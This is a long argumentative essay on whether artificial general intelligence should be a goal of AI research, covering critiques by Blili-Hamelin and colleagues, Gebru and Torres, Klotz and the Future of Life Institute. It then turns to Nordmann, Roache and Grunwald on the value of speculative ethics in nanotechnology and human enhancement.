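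Even when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, the system that overcomes it need not be general. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, using only the order of each protein's amino acids and data on related proteins. AlphaFold cannot write a letter or play chess. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But predicting protein shapes had advantages that many problems lack. Biologists had already worked out well over 100,000 protein structures for AlphaFold to learn from, and anyone could check a prediction against a measured shape. Supporters of AGI can reasonably argue that a general system would be most useful for problems without so many solved examples.

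### One general system or thousands of narrow ones

Supporters also argue that a single general system would be cheaper than a separate system for every task. Suppose that each narrow system costs *c* to build, that the general one costs *G*, and that adapting the general one to a task costs *a*. For *n* tasks, the narrow systems cost *nc* and the general one costs *G* + *na*, so the general system is cheaper when

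*n* > *G* / (*c* − *a*).

With invented figures of $1 billion for *G*, $1 million for *c* and $50,000 for *a*, the general system is cheaper for 1,053 or more tasks, and an economy contains far more than that.

This calculation leaves out the cost of running the systems. If the general model costs one cent more per use, and people use it 100 million times for each task, it costs an extra $1 million per task to run. That exceeds the $950,000 saved by not building a narrow system, so the general model would be more expensive however many tasks it covered. Belova and colleagues, who want small specialist models, rely on running costs when they point out that answering queries now uses more energy than training. The cost argument is therefore strongest for the many tasks that people do rarely and weakest for the few that they do all the time.

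It also matters whether general or specialised systems work better, and in mathematics general models have done well. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems earned a silver-medal score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard on the new problems, working from ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra mathematical training, so the result does not show that generality alone was responsible. But it is evidence against the idea that a specialised system must always beat a general one in its own field.

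Hospitals, courts and insurers have often preferred simple models to complicated ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that most software for predicting crime, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children uses decades-old statistical methods with a few factors chosen by hand. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. A buyer with this worry may turn down a general model even if it is cheaper and more accurate.

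### A distant target that many people share

Finally, supporters argue that the aim of AGI has organised useful work along the way. The Dartmouth group helped found a field of research in 1956, though it did not build a thinking machine. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim, and the company later built AlphaFold.

AlphaFold, however, had a far more exact target than AGI. Since 1994 biologists have run a contest every two years in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers compare the predictions with the measurements. The dream of AGI may have brought people and money to DeepMind, but its researchers used the contest to measure their progress. There is no way to test how much the dream contributed.

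Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that scientists who want an ambitious project need only look at the troubled world around them. This is a fair reply to anyone who says computer scientists need AGI for inspiration, but it does not answer someone who thinks AGI is the quickest way to deal with those troubles.

### The six traps

Salvaggio was one of sixteen researchers who argued against the aim in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They object to AGI as a "north-star goal", a single distant aim that guides a whole field. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though the traps also exist without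 it.

In one trap, which they call the Illusion of Consensus, people who share a word assume they share a goal, and so never discuss what the goal should be. Their examples are press articles, company material and research papers that repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was. Salvaggio adds the example of a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The two began with a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", changed the definition several times, and ended with systems that replace people in mentally demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio says would cover a calculator.

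Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a disputed word can still be useful. People also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, and the disputes help those ideas adapt to new circumstances. The harm comes from hiding the disagreement. An earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), argues that sceptics can make the same mistake if they attack AGI as though its supporters all meant the same thing by it.

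Supercharging Bad Science is about research methods. A researcher who claims that a test measures language understanding has to show that high scores come from understanding and not from something easier, such as recognising common phrases. Scientists call this external validity. If the goal is vague, nobody can say what the test should measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a study that treated a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". They also complain that AI researchers confuse engineering with science, and that some explore their data until they find a pattern and then write as if they had set out to test for it. Salvaggio illustrates the confusion of engineering with science by pointing out that a bridge that bears a load is a success, but does not confirm the hypothesis that bridges understand gravity.

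Researchers do have these bad habits, but they had them before AGI became fashionable. To show that the term makes them worse, someone would have to compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that do not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the claim plausible with examples and an explanation, but they do not measure the effect.

The paper's next trap, Presuming Value-Neutrality, is presenting a goal as purely technical when it contains a choice about what matters. The example is "universal intelligence", a measure by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that scores a system by how well it achieves goals in many environments. Someone still has to decide which abilities deserve credit. If a test of medical skill rewards a fast diagnosis but gives no credit for calming a frightened patient, its designers have judged the worth of nursing, whether they meant to or not. But this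 is an argument for making such choices openly, not necessarily for giving up the goal. Doctors still pursue health, even though the idea of health also contains values, as the paper notes.

A Goal Lottery occurs when people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. The name comes from the "hardware lottery", the theory that neural networks succeeded in the 2010s partly because the available computer chips happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give as an example OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", since investors have an interest in economic value but science and society may need other things. Another example is the race for top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring money and reputation even when they are a poor measure of performance in real use.

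They also recall that the field neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. Supporters of AGI can use this history as well. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says that even many machine-learning researchers once avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" because earlier promises had failed. AGI was then on the losing side of the lottery and is now popular, but neither fact shows whether it is a good goal.

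The authors model the term Generality Debt on "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking a shortcut. Here the shortcut is to rely on a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. The authors list eight things that researchers mean by "general", including the ability to do many tasks, to cope with unfamiliar data and to handle several kinds of input. A system can have one of these without the others. They give the example of a broad benchmark that is presented as a measure of overall ability but is a bundle of separate tests, some of which have little to do with what users need. Salvaggio gives a larger example, that some experts accept rising energy use today in the hope that AGI will later solve the climate crisis.

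Relying on future AI is sometimes reasonable. A mathematician who had put off building a specialised program in 2024 would have had a better general one in 2025. It is harder to justify accepting emissions now in the hope that AGI will help the climate later, because the emissions are certain and AGI may never make up for them.

Normalized Exclusion means leaving the people whom a technology affects, and experts from other fields, out of the choice of goals. AGI talk is said to make this worse because a system that will do everything for everyone seems to need nobody's advice, and because only a few companies can afford the computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could make at least $100 billion in profits, a measure in which patients, teachers and clerks had no say. Salvaggio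 notes that labour unions have had little part in the discussion, although most versions of AGI would transform labour.

Another of the paper's examples, however, suggests that exclusion can undermine modest goals too. Image-recognition software, a narrow tool with a definite purpose, mistook Black people for gorillas, and the fault persisted more than eight years after it became known.

### What to aim at instead

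Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in very specific terms. The field should pursue many goals by many methods and spread computing power among them more evenly. More people should help choose the goals, including users, data workers and experts outside computing.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the objection that AGI should be better defined rather than abandoned. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, like those used for self-driving cars, which would allow regulators to attach particular risks to each level. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs any experience they like and keeps it secret from the AI system and the human it competes with. The hope is that every system will fail in public and that expectations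 will come down. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

The authors suggest that if the field must have a single aim, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it even more. The authors reply that there are established ways to check whether a tool meets its users' needs. This is true of a hearing aid, but less obviously true of a whole field of research.

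Pluralism allows some laboratories to pursue AGI while others pursue different goals. The paper is therefore a good argument against making AGI *the* goal of AI research, but a weaker argument against making it *a* goal. Much of the imbalance comes from private companies, and a conference of researchers cannot redistribute computers owned by companies such as Google.

### Testing a system that has no defined task

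Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's 2024 paper on TESCREAL deals mostly with ideology, but it also contains an engineering objection to AGI that would apply even to a single laboratory. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, whereas undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

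Before using a bolt in a bridge, engineers specify the load it must carry and the temperatures it must endure, then test it under those conditions with a margin to spare. Some people describe AGI as a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Such a system has no standard operating conditions, so nobody can write an equivalent specification for it. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres advise researchers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems instead. The linguist Emily Bender returned to the argument in December 2025, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed a new paper on the definition of AGI on their podcast. Bender credited Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others with the criticism that "AGI is unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal", and complained that the new paper seemed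 merely to cover up this flaw.

The argument that a general system cannot be fully tested should rest on the lack of a specification for its correct behaviour, not on its generality alone. A computer processor has no defined task either, since the same chip may run a game or a heart monitor. But its makers publish exactly what each instruction should do, and engineers can check that it does so. A language model has no comparable specification for its answers.

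AI companies can reply that they test general models for specific uses and dangers. Before a release, the large laboratories check whether a model will help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and government institutes run their own tests. A hospital can likewise test a general model on one defined task, such as diagnosis, by giving it a thousand old patient records and counting its errors.

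A defined task doesn't guarantee a safe product. Epic, an American company that sells software to hospitals, offered a tool designed only to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of the cases and gave many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" what doctors had already noticed. The tool had a narrow purpose, yet it failed in the same way that critics fear general systems will. But outsiders could discover the failure because everyone knew what the tool was supposed to do.

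Gebru and Torres's argument holds up only on the point that tests cannot show a general model to be safe in general, because there is no end to the things it might do. Tests can show that the model is good enough for a particular job, or that it has a particular dangerous ability. A company can work within this limit by restricting the model to jobs that someone has tested. That would be harder with the "highly autonomous" system in OpenAI's charter, which would choose many of its own steps and might take on jobs that nobody had thought of testing.

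### What AI researchers say they prefer

Critics of AGI as an aim often cite a survey that AAAI conducted for its panel report. Given a choice between two priorities, 77 percent of respondents chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI", as Salvaggio quotes the result, and 23 percent chose the direct pursuit.

The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Of all respondents, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a corporate research laboratory. Fifty-three percent came from North America, 20 percent from Asia and 19 percent from Europe. The sample was therefore mainly academic, although companies train the largest models.

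Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The panel warned of self-selection bias in the latter group. If the section on AGI attracted a share somewhere between these, the 77 percent is a share of about 150 to 260 people, not of all 475.

The wording is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and OpenAI would say it wants AGI to have one. A researcher who hopes to build AGI carefully could choose the first answer without contradiction. The result is good evidence that these researchers don't want to pursue AGI regardless of the risks, but it doesn't show that 77 percent reject the aim.

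Salvaggio also argues that AGI is not near, citing the survey's finding that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was a judgement in early 2025 about one method, and someone who held it could still have expected AGI soon by another. Tech Brew (2025) reported a different survey of AI researchers, in which 51 percent said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, without specifying when, and 24 percent disagreed. In the same survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and only 29 percent were in favour, so some of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable did not favour hurrying towards it.

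### Has intelligence been good for the species that has it?

All these arguments assume that general intelligence would be valuable if people could build it. In August 2026 Klotz, who works at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, questioned that assumption on evolutionary grounds. He thinks people overrate intelligence because they judge success by what intelligence produces. He suggests that a cheetah that could think about evolution might conclude that speed was the most valuable trait.

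Klotz proposes judging traits by how long the organisms that have them last. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) for between 2.7 and 3.5 billion. Clever animals did not do better in mass extinctions either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, unfussy about food and able to shelter underground or in water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into the places dinosaurs had left. Klotz also cites a study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Another study found that birds with larger brains have lower death rates. He reconciles the two by saying that a trait can help the individual and endanger the species.

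Klotz's central claim is that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of its own species. Humans took some 290,000 years to invent farming and only about 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from intelligence itself, an AGI that did exactly what people wanted would still bring new dangers, because every powerful ability can be used for harm as well as good. Klotz says that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, though he does not ask for a ban. He also says that if such a system were conscious, its makers would owe it something like what parents owe a child.

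The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because it sets one species against a whole group of species, most of which have died out. The human line of descent is also unbroken and as old as the crab's. Klotz admits that his examples suffer from survivorship bias, since he can only point to lineages that happened to last. The evidence from mass extinctions is similarly flawed. No animal alive 66 million years ago could have foreseen the asteroid, so the impact did not test general intelligence. General intelligence has since made it possible to change an asteroid's orbit, as NASA did in 2022 by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into a small one. Klotz calls the power to prevent extinction the most compelling objection to his view, but he replies that intelligent beings seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them.

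Other species can also ruin their own surroundings. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where they had no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen that kept them alive in winter. Three years later 42 were left. Klotz can still say that humans are unique in the scale of the threat, because the reindeer endangered only one herd, but the example makes it harder to blame intelligence alone.

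Klotz's evidence about species survival is also not directly relevant to the practical case for AGI. Someone who wants AGI to cure cancer isn't claiming that intelligence will keep a species alive for 100 million years. Klotz answers that the practical case is itself a claim about survival, but a cure for blindness or a cheaper house is worth having for other reasons. The useful part of his argument is the warning that an obedient AGI could still be dangerous. That warning doesn't depend on his evidence about horseshoe crabs, and many people who take AGI more seriously than his opponents do have reached it through a more direct argument.

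### Possible, but not to be built yet

Some people want the pursuit of AGI to stop because they think the goal is clear enough and might be achieved, perhaps soon. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows how varied the others were.

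In a poll that accompanied the statement, a majority of respondents called the risks of extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI, according to Transformer. Almost three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and 5 percent wanted none. People readily endorse a reason for caution when nobody asks what they would give up for it, so the poll is better evidence of worry than of support for a ban that might delay new medicines.

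The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, argues in his essay Keep The Future Human against building full AGI as well as superintelligence. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack one of the three, such as a narrow system that designs drugs or a general adviser that only answers questions. He calls these systems tools, though he doesn't claim they are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and full AGI to a pet tiger.

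Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would thus be content with many of the same products as Aguirre. They prefer specific tools because they think AGI is too vague to guide research, whereas he prefers them because he thinks AGI is definite enough to be dangerous. If AGI is as vague as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say, a ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know which systems it covered. Aguirre tries to identify those systems by three properties, although each is a matter of degree.

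The 2025 statement has other weak points. AI researchers disagree so widely about risk that a broad consensus might never form, and a temporary ban would then become permanent. Signatories can reply that drug companies must also prove a product safe before selling it, and that nobody calls this a ban on medicine. But drug trials follow an agreed procedure, and the statement does not set one out. A ban would also have to bind every country able to build such a system, or the most careful developers would stop while the others carried on. No senior leader of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta signed. AiNews' *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* suggests that these companies prefer to build stronger systems while managing the risks through audits and gradual releases, though this is the newsletter's own reading, not the companies' statement.

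On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match that commitment. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

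Amodei's proposals concern how fast companies should develop AI and who should oversee them. A company could adopt all of these proposals and still try to build superintelligence. The 2025 signatories wanted to prohibit building it until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it.

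## The distraction argument as first made about nanotechnology and enhancement

A person can think a future technology is possible, and even desirable, and still doubt that people should be debating it now. One of the most detailed early statements of this doubt came from the ethics of nanotechnology. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that ethics was falling behind the science, and that the use of nanomaterials might be halted unless it caught up. Ethicists responded, and by 2009 the subject had its own journal, *NanoEthics*, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports (Nordmann and Rip, 2009, *Mind the gap revisited*).

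The philosopher Nordmann thought that much of this work was about the wrong subjects. His *If and Then*, published in the journal's first volume, criticises speculative ethics, meaning moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never. He criticises opponents of human enhancement as well as supporters, because a philosopher who argues at length against immortality also treats it as something that will happen.

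He has three complaints about the debaters. They start by saying that something might happen, then treat it as if it were already happening. They use up ethical concern that should go to present technology. And they try to judge transformed human beings without any standpoint from which to do so. His example of the first is the claim that opposing research on immortality is murder, which is also a good test of the other two complaints.

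### Dropping the "if"

Nordmann accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality from someone amounted to murder. He objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts today's research is already complicit in murder. In steps, the faulty argument runs:

1. If doctors could stop people ageing, refusing someone the treatment might amount to killing them.
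2. Doctors can stop people ageing, or soon will.
3. So anyone who questions the research is complicit in killing.

Nobody states step 2 or gives evidence for it, an omission Nordmann calls "foreshortening" the conditional. Even with step 2 supplied, the argument would still fail, because it moves from refusing a patient a treatment that works (step 1) to doubting a research programme that may fail (step 3). Withholding insulin from a diabetic, for example, is very different from thinking that a diabetes study is a poor use of public money.

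Nordmann supports the example with a remark by Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing. De Grey said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But in that remark he compares two ways of saving a life and does not accuse anyone of murder. Nordmann worded the full accusation himself, and his case would be stronger if he had found somebody who made it.

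His other examples come from real texts. A 2006 *Guardian* article predicted that within thirty years people would routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements. It assured readers that this was not far-fetched by pointing to the fierce debate such scenarios had provoked. It cited no brain scientist's opinion.

The draft minutes of a workshop held the same year reported that paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, compared with 2 bits in 2002. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. However, two measurements are not enough to establish a rate of progress. Patients would reach 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters, if they gained another 38 bits every four years, but about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters, if their speed multiplied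 by twenty every four years. Ordinary English speech runs at roughly 750 letters a minute. Nordmann's own objection is more basic. He doubts that spelling by an effort of concentration is an early stage of transmitting thoughts at all, in which case faster spelling would not be progress towards it.

This complaint is sound, but it applies to careless arguments, not to a whole subject. Nordmann agrees that a writer who treats a scenario as hypothetical throughout has done nothing wrong. He sees no harm in asking people whether they would choose their own body and mind if they could have any other, because the question teaches them something about themselves even if no one ever has the choice. He says philosophers take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them without believing them.

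Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, a dissertation on speculation in bioethics, takes this distortion to be Nordmann's main point. On Schick's reading, the ethical analysis itself makes a remote possibility look real. When an ethicist says that society must decide who has a right to immortality, listeners assume that immortality is coming, since otherwise there would be no hurry to decide.

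### The contrast with global warming

A warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if present trends continue has the same if-then form as the claim about immortality. But Nordmann points out that people who heard this warning asked whether they had reason to believe the trend would continue, and whether anyone could stop it. Both questions are about the past and the present, which scientists can measure, and neither assumes a breakthrough or an entirely new technical power. Governments looked for remedies only after satisfying themselves that the danger was real, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Nordmann suspects that the governments did too little.

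On immortality, people following the same order would first ask whether any treatment has slowed ageing in humans. They would then ask what scientists still had to discover to get from slower ageing to unlimited life. They would raise the murder question only if the answers were encouraging.

People have since begun to plan for land that may disappear. A treaty that took effect in 2024 allows up to 280 people a year to move to Australia from Tuvalu, a low-lying island state in the Pacific. This fits Nordmann's order well, because the negotiators had decades of sea-level measurements. But his account leaves out how the checking started. In 1896, before anyone had detected a warming trend caused by human beings, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees. Somebody has to consider an unproven possibility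 worth examining before there is any evidence for it.

### Judging people unlike ourselves

Suppose that scientists could make people immortal, and that someone asks whether immortal lives would be better than present ones. Nordmann argues that an answer requires a standard, and he finds something wrong with every standard on offer:

- The critic might appeal to a fixed human nature and say that people are mortal by nature. But human beings have changed throughout history, and nobody is obliged to accept the metaphysics.
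- The critic might appeal to the way people live now. Careers, marriages and inheritance all assume that people die, but the scenario supposes that those arrangements have gone.
- People alive today might simply declare what is good for people in the future, which is paternalistic.
- They might leave everything to the choices of the immortals. Ethics then has nothing to say, because whatever happens will be what somebody chose.

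He thinks another reason is that people cannot really imagine being something other than what they are. They picture a machine with better settings instead, and he makes the same complaint about the reversal test.

This is Nordmann's weakest argument. The four standards look hopeless only if the judge must see the matter as an immortal would. Nordmann himself allows people to judge other cultures, the past and imagined futures by their own values, provided they remember that others need not share them. A woman of forty deciding whether to support research on ageing can do that. She knows what good health is like, and she may have watched a parent lose it. She could easily be wrong about what life would be like at three hundred, but she doesn't need a theory of human nature to have an opinion about being ninety. The argument is stronger against a complete transformation, such as a merger of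 many minds into one, because she might not know what friendship or pain would mean after it.

Nordmann would have the ethicist ask instead, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" She can answer this from her present position. She can ask how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem that people already recognise, and what it implies about their present lives. Some biomedical researchers, for example, describe the cell as a factory whose machinery breaks down and could be repaired. An ethicist can ask how this picture affects people's understanding of themselves without deciding whether repair machines will ever work.

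He adds that one way to recognise a reasonable scenario is to check whether it supports research that somebody is already funding. This test is practical, but hype can influence funders, and one wealthy enthusiast could make almost any scenario pass by funding a laboratory.

The physicist Richard Jones heard Nordmann present his case at a meeting outside Edinburgh. *Against nanoethics*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, lists several remedies that Nordmann wanted. A committee of historians and statisticians would assess Kurzweil's thesis that technology advances exponentially, and a scientific academy would report on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing could work. Scientists would also tell the public plainly when something breaks no law of physics but engineers still cannot build it.

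### What nanoethics was neglecting

The distraction argument depends on three premises: that ethical attention is limited, that attention spent on incredible futures would otherwise have gone to present problems, and that the present problems deserve it more. In the immortality example, a philosopher who spends a year on the right to live for ever does not spend it on the brain implants that surgeons are already fitting.

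Those implants are the leading example in *Mind the gap revisited*, which Nordmann wrote with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy. In deep-brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain to relieve the tremors of Parkinson's disease. The current can also change the patient's mood and even personality. Nordmann and Rip say that nanoethicists mostly overlooked these effects while they worried about machines that read thoughts, and that they paid little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to alter relations between patients, doctors and hospitals. Nordmann's earlier paper gives two other examples: radio-frequency tags, which were making it possible to build surroundings that track and respond to people, and new materials, which he thought might matter as much as plastics had.

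Nordmann and Rip blame this partly on incentives. Ethicists who discuss a predicted device make the prediction more credible, so the boldest promoters of nanotechnology were the first to invite them. There was also a new market for nanoethics, and startling scenarios are more fun to write about than hospital monitors. In one book on nanoethics, the editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the ethicists could have done.

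They recommend that ethicists examine the quality of promises, including how university press offices and the media present them. They also want ethicists to stop discussing "nanotechnology" as a single thing. Antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different moral questions, and neither has much to do with a new industrial revolution.

The examples are good, but a two-page commentary could not show how much attention the neglected subjects had lost. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) cites a study which found that enhancement had grown faster than any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine over recent decades. It also reports that a Google Scholar search finds far more on "human enhancement" than on "poverty ethics" or "preventable disease ethics". The search proves little, because people who write about the ethics of poverty rarely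 call it "poverty ethics". The growth of work on enhancement also does not show that work on other subjects shrank as a result.

*Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones (Gareth Jones, an anatomist and bioethicist in New Zealand), describes a case in which one issue does seem to have crowded out others. Ethicists who wrote about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of the embryo and largely neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. This supports the claim that ethical attention is scarce. But scientists were already destroying embryos, so the issue that took the attention was also a present-day one.

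King and colleagues then make the argument a matter of justice. They say that moral reflection is scarce, and that philosophers who use it on imaginary problems allow famine, exploitation and unequal health to continue. This argument is too broad to help Nordmann and Rip. Someone who accepted it might also have to give up the ethics of hospital monitors, since famine is worse. It also assumes that a philosopher who stopped working on immortality would turn to famine and do some good there, when many would probably choose another topic in philosophy.

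### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, writing in the same journal in 2008, defended speculation against the claim that ethicists waste a scarce resource by speculating. She concluded that speculation was a red herring.

One of her reasons is that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Researchers choose their projects long before there is a product to examine. Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology, points out that nobody may know at the stage of fundamental research what devices will result, so ethical reflection on their consequences may be "wholly speculative". Ethicists who waited for likely products would therefore say nothing while the research was easiest to redirect. Nordmann can answer that he wants ethicists to examine promises and funding at this stage. But a committee choosing whether to fund research on ageing or a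 malaria vaccine also has to speculate about what each would be worth if it succeeded.

Roache also argues that the rule would exclude some of the most important ethical projects. These include work to prevent disasters that will probably never happen. Engineers design nuclear power stations to withstand accidents that they expect less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and it would be foolish to tell them to concentrate on more likely events. They also include efforts to achieve something good that looks improbable. When campaigners in London set out to abolish the slave trade in 1787, a sensible observer would have expected them to fail. Their chances depended partly on whether people were willing to imagine success and work for it. The rule would also exclude thought experiments if it covered every unlikely scenario, but Nordmann explicitly exempts them.

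Roache thinks likelihood is only one of the things that should decide what people work on. She criticises a proposal to consider only "credible" threats because, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it is worth preparing even for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. She adds that people's estimates of likelihood are unreliable because they shift with how much people like the prospect, how familiar it is and whether they feel in control of it. In her view, ethicists and scientists should aim at whatever is most valuable, whether it is present or future, likely or unlikely.

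Schick complains that Roache misunderstood Nordmann, whose main worry was distortion rather than waste. Roache deliberately addressed only waste, because she thought Nordmann's other complaints made no compelling case against speculation by themselves. Her reply therefore doesn't excuse anyone who treats a hypothetical future as fact, but it does refute the idea that ethicists waste their time by considering a future just because it is improbable.

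### When a small probability justifies attention

The disagreement about priorities is easier to see with numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a problem arises, *H* the number of people it would harm, and *r* the share of that harm which a year's work now would prevent. The work can be expected to spare

*p* × *H* × *r*

people, and it is a better use of the year than the alternative if this exceeds what the alternative would achieve. In the table, which uses invented figures, the alternative is a year spent improving the consent rules for brain implants already in use.

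| A year's work on | Chance the problem arises | People harmed | Share of harm prevented | People spared, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules for present implants | certain | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| A remote danger that people can prepare for now | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 5% | 500 |
| A remote danger that nobody can do much about yet | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | 10 |
| A far more remote danger | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 5% | 0.5 |

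A 1 in 1,000 chance justifies the work in one case and not in another, so Roache is right that a low probability does not settle whether the work is worth doing. But Nordmann's instinct is often right in practice, because *r* tends to be small for technologies that nobody can yet describe. Ethicists who work on the problem later will know what the technology is.

Supporters of research on immortality can put very large numbers into this formula. Roughly 100,000 people a day die of causes linked to ageing. A debate with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a cure forward by one day would therefore postpone 100 deaths on average, which would make it look about as valuable as the consent rules. But nobody has evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. The chance might be 1 in a billion, so the result depends on which probability someone chooses.

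This is a good reason to check first, as Nordmann asks. Suppose an ethicist thinks it equally likely that a danger has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million, with the other figures as in the second and fourth rows. If she works on it for a year without checking, she spares about 250 people on average. If she instead spends the first of fifty working weeks finding out which figure is right, and then chooses the better project, she has an even chance of sparing people at a rate of 500 or 100 a year. That averages 300, or 294 after subtracting the lost week. Checking therefore spares about 44 more people, assuming that a week is enough to find out and that the benefit grows steadily with the time spent.

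Physicists carried out a check of this kind in 2008, when two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A safety group reported that cosmic rays had been producing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, on the Earth and throughout the universe, without any such result. This made an ethical debate about destroying the planet unnecessary, but the group could give its answer only because some people were willing to discuss a far-fetched possibility.

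### Grunwald and the uses of speculation

Grunwald, a German philosopher and physicist who studies the consequences of technology, agrees with the critics that much of the debate on enhancement is pure speculation. But he thinks speculation has a place if people clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on. For immortality, this might mean separating what scientists have shown (some drugs lengthen the lives of mice), what supporters assume (similar drugs would do the same for people) and what they hope (the gains would have no limit).

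Grunwald also denies that such work can ever be applied ethics, and calls it "explorative philosophy". On this view, a philosopher may ask what the wish for immortality reveals about people today, but should not draw up rules for distributing immortality. This is a sensible warning against writing regulations for a technology nobody can describe. But the boundary between applied ethics and explorative philosophy is not sharp. Grunwald himself says that the ethics of technology regularly deals with uncertain knowledge, and a drug in early trials is somewhere between speculation and a finished product.

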